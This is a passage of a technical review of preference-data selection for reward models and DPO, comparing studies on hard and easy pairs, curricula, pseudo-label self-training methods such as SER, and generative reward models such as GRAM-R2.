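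One experiment suggests that the very hardest pairs in SHP are poor training data. Training on the hardest 5% gave an overall score of 62.8, compared with 70.6 for the hardest 10%, 71.1 for the hardest 15% and 70.1 for the full set. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the low score, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the 10% of UltraFeedback that worked well.

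### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues recommend the opposite. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks pairs by held-out loss and trains only on those with the lowest loss. For UltraFeedback, they keep the easiest half. The table compares this with ordinary DPO on all the pairs, using win rates on two sets of chat questions and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model and training pairs | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
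|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all | 12.5 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 28.9 | 27.1 | 17.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, all | 15.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24.1 | 48.8 |

The reported gain of 9 to 16 points is in the raw win rate. Correcting for length reduces it to 12 points for Mistral and about 7 for Llama, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses. They took the chat results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, so different training settings may also contribute to the gain. But in their own runs across four models, which used the same settings for both sets of pairs, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Most of the benefit came from leaving those pairs out, since sorting the easy pairs instead of shuffling them made little difference.

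Their explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test it, they trained Qwen models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, in order of increasing held-out loss, and measured quality along the way. Quality peaked after about 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. A reward model judged quality, and the percentages are the peaks of fitted curves, but larger models did peak later, which is consistent with the explanation.

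The evidence against wrong labels as the explanation is weaker. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, but it could have helped only if more than half of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore shows that most of the hard labels are correct, but a large minority could still be wrong. In another test, Gao and colleagues used a reward model to find and flip individual suspect labels, which raised Mistral's length-corrected win rate by only 0.3 points. That is better evidence, although the reward model may have missed many of the errors.

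The examples they print suggest both explanations are partly right. In the easiest Argilla pairs, the losing response answers a simple question in a giddy, childlike voice. Near the point where performance starts to fall, the labels are correct but the tasks require skill, such as adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. In some of the hardest pairs, the response in the giddy voice is labelled the winner. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from the preceding text. The labelled loser answers "Yes", while the labelled winner gushes about the tournament and never picks an option.

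A larger model could learn to add long numbers, so more capacity should help with pairs of that kind. It shouldn't help with the World Cup pair, where the label contradicts a rule the model has correctly learned from the rest of the data. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely mislabelled.

Dropping hard pairs can also hurt a model's math performance. When only 50% of the pairs were kept, Mistral's GSM8K accuracy fell to 14.5%, less than half its score after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of much of the mathematics data and partly to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring program didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised accuracy to 28.6%.

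### Why the two studies disagree

| | Keeping the hardest pairs | Dropping the hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Signed gap from a model trained elsewhere | Held-out loss from models trained on half of the same dataset |
| Share kept | 10% | 50% of UltraFeedback |
| Models trained | A 2B reward model and an 8B chatbot | Chatbots of 7B to 9B |
| Main tests | RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench |

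Both measures rank a pair as hard when a model's prediction differs from the label, but the difference may mean different things. A model trained on half of a dataset has learned that dataset's conventions, so a label it fails to predict probably conflicts with the other labels. A model trained on other data may fail because the dataset reflects different preferences, which a new model would have to learn. If so, the hard pairs of Qi and colleagues would contain more useful information and fewer mistakes.

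The amount of data also matters. Qi and colleagues found that training on their hard pairs beat Selective DPO on all four datasets. But they gave Selective DPO only 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few of the easiest pairs gives worse results. Their description of Selective DPO also mentions wide margins and low reward model uncertainty instead of the held-out loss used in the published method, so they may have tested a different method.

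The findings conflict partly because they come from different tests. A reward model has to distinguish between responses that differ slightly, and hard pairs train it to do that. A chatbot answering everyday questions may gain more from clear examples of good and bad answers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because both groups trained 8-billion-parameter models with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. The hardest tenth matched the full set on length-corrected win rate (18.41% against 18.44%), while the easiest half beat the full set by nearly 7 points. Qi and colleagues never found a length-corrected gain above 2.4 points from keeping only hard pairs for chatbots on any of their four datasets. For chatbots, the reported benefit of dropping hard pairs is therefore considerably larger than that of keeping only hard pairs.

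### Close pairs and disputed pairs

A signed ranking can't separate the effect of close calls from the effect of disputed labels. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Less is More*. From each of three datasets, they took 2,000 pairs with a wide margin in favor of the labelled winner, 2,000 with a margin near zero, and 2,000 with a wide margin against the labelled winner. They measured margins with a Skywork reward model trained elsewhere, and again with a small language model they had trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with DPO and used GPT-4 to judge how often each trained model's answers beat reference answers.

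| Training pairs | TL;DR (summaries) | HH (dialogue) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Reward model's margin: most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Reward model's margin: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Reward model's margin: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| DPO margin: most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| DPO margin: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
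| DPO margin: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Training on the close pairs gave worse results than training on random ones in all six comparisons, but only by 3 to 10 points. Training on the most disputed pairs was worse by 14 to 57 points. Disputed labels are therefore much more harmful than close calls, and a method that ranks pairs by signed gap selects the disputed pairs first.

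These results only weakly support the idea that disagreement with an outside model is less of a warning sign. On the dialogue data, the pairs the outside reward model disagreed with most were far less harmful than those the model trained on the same dataset disagreed with most, but on UltraFeedback they were more harmful. The size of the selection may matter more. Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs, about 3% of UltraFeedback, so they tested only the extreme end of the ranking, while a tenth of the dataset also includes milder disagreements. Even so, it is hard to explain why the hardest tenth worked as well as it did for Qi and colleagues.

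The training curves are also evidence against the capacity explanation. The model fitted the most disputed pairs as quickly as the most clearly labelled ones, while its loss on the close pairs stayed high. A small model can evidently learn reversed preferences when it trains on them alone. The pairs with the highest held-out loss may therefore be harmful because the model learns them, rather than because it lacks the capacity to.

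Deng and colleagues recommend choosing pairs that both margins support. They convert each margin into a probability that the label is right, and combine the two probabilities as if the sources were independent:

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 gets a combined score of 0.99, a pair with 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.79, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5. One doubtful source is enough to move a pair well down the ranking. This helps because the two kinds of margin are only weakly correlated, so each can reveal errors that the other doesn't.

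On the summaries, 2,000 pairs chosen this way gave a win rate of 83.3%, compared with 36.8% for the full dataset. On the dialogue data, they gave 90.3%, slightly below the full dataset's 92.0%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a tenth of UltraFeedback reached a length-corrected win rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.3% when trained on all the pairs.

This amounts to confidence filtering of outside labels. It removes mistakes, but it also removes correct labels that contradict both models, such as one that marks a polished falsehood as the worse response when both models prefer it. The tests measured chatbot quality, so they don't show what a reward model would lose if it were never trained on such pairs.

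### Another loss for close pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, suggest that the problem with close pairs is the DPO loss. They measure a pair's difficulty by the margin between the ratings a language model gave its two responses. The higher-rated response is always labelled the winner, so the margin is never negative and a pair ranks as hard only if its responses are similar in quality.

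DPO rewards a wider gap between the scores of the winning and losing responses, and that gap can widen even as both responses become less likely. The risk is greatest when the responses are nearly identical, because a change that makes the losing response less likely tends to do the same to the winning one. MixDPO uses the DPO loss on pairs with clearly different ratings. For the 7,387 closest pairs in UltraFeedback, it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which makes the winning response more likely and ignores the losing one.

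| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 16.8 | 9.4 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 30.4 | 8.9 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 36.7 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard. It is also sensitive to the cut-off that determines how many pairs go to supervised fine-tuning. When Pang and colleagues moved about 18,700 pairs there, the length-corrected win rate fell to 6.5%, and with about 30,700 it fell to 3.8%. Swapping the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth, so that the closest went through DPO, reduced the win rate from 14.4% to 8.7%. The close pairs helped only in small numbers and with a suitable loss.

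The same table weakens the case for dropping hard pairs. Selective DPO nearly doubled the raw win rate but slightly lowered the length-corrected one, so much of its advantage may come from longer answers. Pang and colleagues were testing a competing method and used a different judge, GPT-4.1. In another of their experiments, Selective DPO scored 3.3% and ordinary DPO scored 19.5%, a gap large enough to suggest that either the method is fragile or the run went wrong.

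An ordinary reward model gives each response a score, not a probability, so it can't make both responses less likely in this way. Studies that use DPO may therefore overstate how much close pairs would harm a reward model. Developers also can't simply copy the remedy, because supervised fine-tuning has no direct equivalent for a reward model.

### Close pairs that people have labelled

The most relevant evidence for reward models comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI study. The study trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and used it to improve a language model with reinforcement learning. According to Pace and colleagues, filtering those human labels by confidence made the reward model worse, whereas filtering pseudo-labels improved their own reward model.

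Pace and colleagues offer two conjectures about the difference. The first is that filtering human labels shrinks a dataset that is expensive to replace, while a developer can generate more synthetic pairs almost for free. The second is that noisy pairs near the boundary between winning and losing responses may still be useful if people label them, because people's judgments are closer to the true preferences than the model's.

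The loss of data alone could explain the result. Suppose people label 1,000 pairs, with 85% accuracy on the half they are confident about and 65% on the half they are unsure about. By the earlier n(2a − 1)² rule, the confident half is equivalent to 245 perfect labels and the whole set to 250. Filtering would then do slightly worse even if close pairs were no more informative than others.

An experimenter could separate the two conjectures by training one reward model on the filtered set and another on a random set of the same size. If only the number of labels matters, the filtered set should produce a clearly better model because its labels are more accurate. If the random set produces the better model, the close pairs must contain useful information that the confident pairs lack.

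The gradient calculation gives some reason to expect that hard pairs help when the labels come from outside the model. On a pair where the model has 50% confidence, a label from a person who is right only 65% of the time gives an expected gradient of 0.15 toward the right answer. That is more than a calibrated model's own label gives at any level of confidence.

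## Starting with easy pairs and moving to hard ones

A developer could combine confidence filtering and hard-example mining by training the reward model on easy pairs first and on hard ones once it has improved. Researchers call an order from easy to hard a curriculum, and the reverse an anti-curriculum.

In self-training, the order of training can change the labels, whereas labels from an outside source stay the same. The earlier toy model started with a wrong weight of −0.1 on cited sources. Both responses to pair B are accurate, but only the right one cites a source. Training on pairs A and B together left the model 61% confident in the wrong response to pair B. If the model instead trains on pair A before labeling pair B, the weight on sources rises to 0.03, so it labels pair B correctly. Training on that label then raises the weight to 0.52 and makes the model 63% confident in the right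 response.

Moving from easy pairs to hard ones can also entrench a mistake. If the easy pairs taught the model to favor longer responses, it would label the hard pairs by length and then train on those labels.

### Curricula with outside labels

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the standard definition of a curriculum in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). Each training example has a weight, which starts low for difficult examples and never falls. The mix of examples becomes more varied over time, until the model trains on the full dataset. They compare this to the known method of solving a smoothed version of a hard optimisation problem first, then using that solution as the starting point for the original problem.

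In their clearest test, Bengio and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell drawings of rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It trained first on the simplest cases (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and then switched to the full range. Over 20 runs per setting, the best results came from spending 128 of the 256 allowed passes on the simple shapes. The network with the curriculum saw more examples in total, so they also trained one on both sets mixed together. The network trained on the mixture did significantly worse, about as well as one that switched after only 16 passes. Training on the simple shapes alone gave poor results.

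In another test, easy examples helped without any ordering. A simple classifier trained on 50 points from two overlapping clusters had an error rate of 17.1%. When the experimenters kept only the points that the best possible classifier would get right, the error fell to 16.3%. The gain was small, and selecting the points required knowing the best classifier in advance.

Later results on curricula conflicted, so Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers for a much larger comparison in *When Do Curricula Work?* They ranked each image by how reliably networks that had not trained on it predicted its label. They started training on part of the dataset and added the rest at one of 180 rates, beginning with the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection. The random version shows whether a growing dataset helps regardless of order.

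With about 100 passes through the data, no order beat ordinary training once they allowed for the number of settings they had tried. The results changed in two situations:

- **Short training.** With about five passes or one, starting with easy images helped and starting with hard ones didn't. At one pass, a growing set in random order also beat ordinary training.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers scrambled 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the labels. Starting with easy images won by a large margin at every level.

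The second result depends less on order than it seems to, because the gain came from leaving out bad labels. At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never added the scrambled images. At 40%, none of the schedules tested could leave them out entirely. Gao and colleagues similarly found that excluding hard pairs mattered more than sorting the rest.

Reward model training resembles both situations, because He and colleagues made only one pass through their data per round and preference labels are noisy. This is a reason to expect a curriculum to help, but Wu and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, while a reward model starts from a pretrained language model.

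The benefit of a curriculum when some labels are wrong probably doesn't carry over to self-training. Scrambled labels contradict what a network learns from the other images, so the images with those labels rank as difficult and come last. But the pairs a reward model confidently mislabels look like the easiest in the pool, so a curriculum would start with them.

### The amount of data

Two studies with outside labels suggest that which examples are best to train on depends on how many the developer has. *Beyond neural scaling laws*, a 2022 study of how to shrink labelled datasets, found that it is best to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce. A plausible reason is that easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, while hard ones only help refine it. Error normally falls slowly as a dataset grows, following a power law. The same study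 showed that error could in theory fall exponentially if developers discarded the right examples, and found that it fell faster than usual on three image datasets.

A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argued that discarding examples based on a score generally works badly when 30% or less of the data remains. Qi and colleagues kept only 10% of their preference pairs, but their hard pairs still beat random ones on three of the four kinds of test, perhaps because fine-tuning a pretrained model needs less data.

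*Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) found a similar reversal in choosing which unlabelled examples to label. When a developer can afford only a few labels, it is best to label typical examples, and most methods that select examples the model is unsure about do worse than random selection. With a larger budget, it is better to favor atypical examples, and selecting those the model is unsure about becomes worthwhile. The reversal appeared both in a theoretical model and in experiments.

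It can be hard to tell whether a project has reached the point where it should switch from easy examples to hard ones. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes SelectAL, a method that compares a strategy of each type with random selection before deciding. For reward models, the number of labels may not be enough to locate the switch. A large language model has already learned from pretraining that a relevant answer is better than an irrelevant one, so a few thousand preference labels might put it in the same position as an image classifier with many more. If so, outside labels on hard pairs would become useful early. Neither study tested this.

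### A curriculum of pseudo-labels

*Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to self-training. Its image classifier labels the whole unlabelled pool but at first trains only on its most confident labels. The share used for training grows each round, for example from the top fifth to the top two-fifths. The model restarts from its initial weights before each round, so mistakes it learned earlier can persist only through the labels.

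With a fixed threshold, more labels pass as the model becomes more confident, whether or not it has improved. A percentile cutoff lets the developer control how fast the training set grows, but it can also admit poor labels, because the top two-fifths by confidence are added even if the model is guessing on many of them.

With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, the method reached 94.91% accuracy, an error rate of about 5.1%. Arazo and colleagues had an error rate of 6.90% with the same number of labels and both of their remedies for confirmation bias, though differences in the networks and training may explain part of the gap. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the method reached 68.87% accuracy with a tenth of the labels. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues credit both the curriculum and the restarts. *ACPL* (2021) proposes the opposite order, an anti-curriculum of pseudo-labels, for medical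 images.

A reward model could use the same procedure, and He and colleagues already restart theirs each round. The last rounds are the riskiest because they add the pairs whose labels the model is least sure of. Earlier rounds would need to have made the model more accurate on those pairs, as in the toy example, and not just more confident.

### SER, a reward model that changes its own filter

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) tried to build a curriculum into reward model self-training. Their method, SER, appeared at a conference in 2025.

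1. Train a reward model on 15% of the labelled pairs and hide the other labels.
2. Score every response in the remaining pairs, and use the sigmoid to turn each score into a number between 0 and 1. The method treats this number as the probability that the response is good.
3. Look for pairs with one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. If there are enough of them (about 600 for the HH-RLHF dataset), the model is in "Status 1", the easier stage, and trains on those pairs.
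4. If there are too few, look for pairs whose two probabilities differ by at least 0.3. If there are enough of these, the model is in "Status 2", the harder stage, and trains on them instead.
5. If there are too few of either, stop. Otherwise return to step 2, keeping the training data from earlier rounds.

In the experiments, the first two rounds used the easier stage and the third used the harder one. The rule for switching is odd because a model moves on when it finds too few clear pairs, even though Huang and colleagues describe the easier stage as a foundation for the harder one. The rule makes sense if used pairs leave the pool, but not if the model can't distinguish good responses from bad.

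The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for the main HH-RLHF result and for two other datasets.

| Dataset and model | Seed labels only | After SER | All outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 2 13B | 66.5 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| Stack Overflow, Llama 3 8B | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |
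| Stack Overflow, Mistral 7B | 68.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| Stack Overflow, Llama 2 13B | 65.1 | 69.2 | 68.7 |

On HH-RLHF, SER closed 86% of the gap between training on the seed labels and training on the full set, close to the 88% that He and colleagues reported for the same language model on other data. In all twelve combinations of three models and four datasets, SER came within about 2 points of training on every outside label, and it did better in five of them.

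SER also improved scores on RewardBench's Chat Hard test. Llama 3 8B scored 44.1% after training on the UltraFeedback seed labels and 58.2% after SER, and the other two models gained 6 to 8 points. Self-training therefore doesn't always lower scores on this test, although PairRM did get worse when it trained on its own labels.

The 15% figure understates how many outside labels SER used. Before any reward modelling, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each language model on the winning responses from a separate 30% of the dataset, and they needed labels to know which responses had won. The seed set was 15% of another 65%, or just under 10% of the whole. In total, SER used labels on about 40% of the data, compared with 95% for the fully labelled version. Comparing the two is still fair because both started from the same fine-tuned model.

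Huang and colleagues also varied the seed labels on HH-RLHF. With 60% of the human labels, SER reached 71.8%, above the 70.5% from using all of them. Some of the human labels may have been wrong and the model's confident picks better, but there was no run with 60% of the labels and no SER, so it is unclear how much self-training contributed. Replacing the human seed labels with GPT-4o's lowered accuracy only from 68.6% to 67.6%. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4o labels cost $0.0135 each, while SER with human seed labels cost $0.10 per pair overall. Labelling every pair with GPT-4o would have cost less than a seventh as much, but they didn't test a reward model trained that way.

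### The harder stage is a stricter filter

The first filter requires a gap of just over 0.1 between the two probabilities, and the second requires at least 0.3. The "harder" stage therefore includes only pairs whose probabilities are further apart. Converting the probabilities back to scores and applying the Bradley–Terry formula gives the model's confidence in its pick for some invented pairs.

| Probability that each response is good | Gap | Confidence in the pick | Easier stage | Harder stage |
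|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 and 0.44 | 0.12 | 62% | keeps | drops |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 | 99% | keeps | keeps |
| 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.35 | 93% | drops | keeps |
| 0.60 and 0.52 | 0.08 | 58% | drops | drops |

The lowest confidence that can pass is about 60% in the easier stage and 78% in the harder one. The harder stage adds pairs like the one in the third row, where the model considers both responses good (or both bad) but clearly prefers one. A person might well find such pairs harder to judge, but the model's confidence is at least 79% on every pair that qualifies only in the harder stage. Hard-example mining would look for pairs like the one in the last row, which neither stage admits.

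The line between good and bad responses is also partly arbitrary, because the scores have no fixed zero point. A pair with scores of 0.3 and −0.3 has probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 and passes the first filter. If the model scored every response 1 point higher, the same pair would have probabilities of 0.79 and 0.67 and would fail both filters, although the margin would still be 0.6.

SER therefore moves from a loose confidence filter to a stricter one that covers more kinds of pair, not to hard-example mining. Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying three values for each, including 0.75 and 0.25 for the first filter and 0.5 for the second. The loosest setting worked best every time, so an even looser filter might have done better. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a moderate threshold beat a strict one.

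### Did the switch help?

The first round of SER raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, roughly half the total gain. The second round added the least, and one model, Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback, got worse. Accuracy rose again in the third round, after the switch, and Huang and colleagues conclude that considering different learning states is "essential".

The experiments don't support that conclusion, because no run keeps the first filter for a third round. The third round changed the filter, added data and trained the model for longer, and any of these could explain the gain. A fair test would be to train copies of the model from the end of round two on equal numbers of pairs from each filter. Another copy, trained again on the data it already had, would show the effect of extra training alone.

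Extra training could also matter in the first round. The seed model's 56.9% on HH-RLHF is low for a reward model trained on about 11,500 pairs, so it may not have finished learning from them. More passes over the seed labels might have produced part of the gain without any pseudo-labels.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the third round widened the score differences between responses of similar quality. They interpret this as better discrimination, but hard pseudo-labels widen these differences even when the labels are wrong. The rise in accuracy is better evidence of improvement, though it doesn't show that the switch caused it.

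### The convergence theorem

A theorem in the paper states that, under two premises, SER's accuracy never falls from one round to the next and eventually settles at a fixed level. The theorem applies to a model that classifies single responses as good or bad, not to one that compares pairs.

The first is that the seed model is right more than half the time. This is easy to achieve on average, but a model can still fall short on an important group of pairs, as Llama 3 8B did on Chat Hard.

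The second assumption is that, in every round, the predictions confident enough to pass the filter are right more than half the time. That is plausible for the first round, but extending it to every later round assumes that confirmation bias won't set in.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. According to the proof, training on mostly correct labels reinforces correct predictions, so the new model must be at least as accurate as the old one. In an invented counterexample, a model labels 100 responses. It assigns high confidence to 50 of them, which it scores by length, and gets 45 right. It assigns low confidence to the other 50, which it scores by factual accuracy, and gets 40 right, so its overall accuracy is 85%.

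The model then retrains on its 50 confident labels. Length predicts all of them perfectly, so the new model could learn to judge by length alone. If length doesn't predict quality among the other 50 responses, the new model would be right on about 25 of them, and its accuracy would fall to 70%. This could happen even though the confident labels were more accurate than the original model and 90% correct, far above the 50% that the theorem requires.

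Accuracy can fall in practice too. Arazo and colleagues started with image classifiers that were right about 56% of the time, and plain self-training seems to have made them worse. The theorem would rule out both this result and the drop in SER's second round if its premises held.

The theorem requires an "appropriate choice" of threshold but doesn't define one. The proof also needs a reason why correct labels on confident examples should improve predictions on the others. In the theorem of Wei and colleagues, the expansion condition supplies that reason. Without one, the convergence result doesn't guarantee any improvement, because an accuracy that never falls and can't exceed 100% must converge, but it could converge to the accuracy of the seed model. Huang and colleagues write that a rigorous analysis of why the method works is still needed.

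### Curricula for preference pairs with outside labels

Several recent methods, most of them for DPO, sort preference pairs by difficulty, but the labels don't come from the model being trained. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers both how difficult the prompt is and how easy the two responses are to tell apart. Pang and colleagues' MixDPO starts with the pairs whose ratings differ most.

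Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, tested curricula on reward models directly. They produced pairs of different difficulty by giving a language model different instructions, and trained the reward model in four equal stages:

1. A response written under instructions to be good, against one written under instructions to be bad.
2. An ordinary response against a deliberately bad one.
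3. A deliberately good response against an ordinary one.
4. Two ordinary responses, with the winner chosen by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The first three stages need no judge, because the instructions given to the language model determine the label. This works only if the model follows them. GPT-4o checked the labels in the two middle stages and disagreed with 11 to 15% of them when a 2-billion-parameter model had written the responses, but with only 1 to 3% when a 32-billion-parameter model had written them.

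Lin and colleagues then used each reward model to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o compared the chatbot's answers with those of the untrained model. The win rates below are for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, in that order.

| Order of the four stages | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 92 / 93 / 88 | 93 / 95 / 92 |
| Random | 85 / 85 / 82 | 86 / 87 / 85 |
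| Hard to easy | 82 / 81 / 75 | 80 / 82 / 81 |

The differences are large, since win rates in the main experiments usually varied by only 1 to 4 points between runs. But the random version shuffled the stages and not the individual pairs, so it still trained on one kind of pair at a time. A model trained in stages can lose some of what it learned early on. In the hard-to-easy order, it finishes with exaggerated contrasts that look little like the responses it will score during reinforcement learning. Finishing with realistic pairs may therefore matter more than starting with easy ones. The comparison doesn't include training on all the pairs mixed together, which would help separate these explanations.

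A second experiment isolates the effect of order better. Lin and colleagues used only ordinary pairs, all labelled by the 70-billion-parameter judge. The reward model being trained sorted these pairs by its own margins, then trained on those with the widest margins first and the narrowest last. The win rate was 1 to 7 points higher than with conventional training on ordinary pairs in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, although the smallest gains are within the variation between runs.

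Sorting pairs by the margins of a separate, much larger reward model worked less well, with a lower win rate than conventional training in four of the nine combinations. Which pairs are easy seems to depend on the model being trained, so that model's own confidence can be useful for ordering them even when another model supplies the labels.

Easy pairs alone were not enough. An earlier method that trains only on the deliberately good and bad responses did worse than conventional training in seven of the nine combinations, tied in one and did better in one. The reward models evidently learned something from the hard pairs, even though the labels on those pairs were less reliable. On a set of summaries where people had recorded their confidence in each choice, the 70-billion-parameter judge was less accurate on the pairs people had found difficult.

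## Getting a better label for an uncertain pair

A reward model can learn something from hard pairs even when their labels are unreliable, so it should learn more from the same pairs with more accurate labels. A developer can get more accurate labels by having the model reason in writing before it picks, by collecting several verdicts on each pair, or by paying for an outside label.

Suppose the model's pick is right with probability a, and another source is right with probability b and makes unrelated mistakes. By the earlier gradient calculation, the other source's label gives a larger expected push toward the truth than the model's own label does. The difference is b − a, the gap in accuracy between the two sources, and it doesn't depend on the model's confidence, which cancels out.

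If a person is right 90% of the time, their label is 40 percentage points more likely to be correct than the model's on a pair where the model has a 50% chance of being right. The difference rises to 60 points on a pair where the model is 90% confident but has only a 30% chance of being right. On a true tie, the person's label is no better than the model's, because nobody can do better than chance.

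### Reasoning before the verdict

Most reward models output only a score. A generative reward model can write an assessment of both responses, working through any algebra, before it names the better one. Training such a model usually requires rationales, the written reasons behind each label, which most preference datasets don't include.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, trained a second model to supply the missing rationales. Their procedure has six steps.

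1. Train a 14-billion-parameter model on 40,500 pairs for which people had explained their choices. Given a pair and its label, this "preference-proving model" writes a justification for the label.
2. Use it to write rationales for 1 million labelled pairs, and train an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model to write a rationale and then a verdict.
3. Have the reward model label a new batch of 750,000 unlabelled pairs, taking a majority vote over several runs.
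4. Remove overlong and malformed examples and keep the 500,000 labels with the highest confidence. The preference-proving model writes rationales for these.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the data so far, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until it has used three batches.
6. Fine-tune the result on the 40,500 pairs with human explanations.

The preference-proving model writes four candidate rationales for each label, and a formula picks one:

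score = −log P(rationale given the pair and label) / log P(rationale alone).

The formula favors rationales that fit this pair much better than they fit pairs in general. Suppose a detailed rationale has a log-probability of −100 alone and −40 given the pair, so it scores −0.4. A stock phrase about clarity and helpfulness might have log-probabilities of −33 and −30, for a lower score of −0.91. Choosing among four candidates worked better than taking the first one, and choosing among eight added little more.

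The table compares the result with two models trained on the same million labels. The first five score columns come from RM-Bench. The last is the overall score on JudgeBench, which tests judgments on difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions.

| Reward model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 70.2 | 78.3 | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
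| Verdict without reasoning | 74.8 | 81.1 | 72.5 | 88.6 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R2 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 96.2 | 85.7 | 81.0 |

GRAM-R2 scored about 8 points higher than the model that gives verdicts without reasoning on mathematics, code and safety, but only 1 point higher on chat. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning helps most when a careful reader can work out the answer. The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning, where a chatbot trained with GRAM-R2 had a length-corrected win rate of 13.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.2% for the verdict-only model and 7.4% for the score-only one.

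The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that the pseudo-labels themselves contributed little.

| Version | RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7 |
| Reward model's own rationales on the unlabelled pairs | 84.1 |
| Without the million labelled pairs | 82.6 |
| Without any rationales | 80.4 |

The version in the last row trained on both the million outside labels and the pseudo-labels, but scored only 1.2 points higher than the verdict-only model, which trained on the outside labels alone. Adding rationales raised the score by another 5.3 points.

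Some of that gain came from the preference-proving model, which is larger than the reward model and learned from human explanations. In a smaller test with 100,000 labelled pairs, Wang and colleagues found that rationales from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the human explanations led to an RM-Bench score of 72.6, compared with 64.7 for rationales from GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained for the task. GRAM-R2 therefore works partly by applying what a model learned from 40,500 human explanations to 2.5 million pairs.

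The preference-proving model also can't reject a bad label, because its task is to justify whichever label it receives. If the reward model picks a polished but false response, the next round of training will include an argument for it. The only safeguards are the reward model's own reasoning, the majority vote and the confidence filter. Keeping 500,000 pairs per round after filtering gave better results than keeping 300,000 or 700,000.

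### Asking the same question several times

A generative reward model can reach different verdicts on the same pair, because it samples its words at random. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, used the agreement between verdicts to make pseudo-labels. Their model assesses each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for the first response or +1 for the second. The pseudo-label is the sign of

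average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels.

Suppose five of the eight current verdicts favor the second response, for an average of 0.25. If the earlier labels were −1, −1, −1 and +1, their average is −0.5. The sum is −0.25, so the label favors the first response even though most of the current verdicts favor the second. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label in that round.

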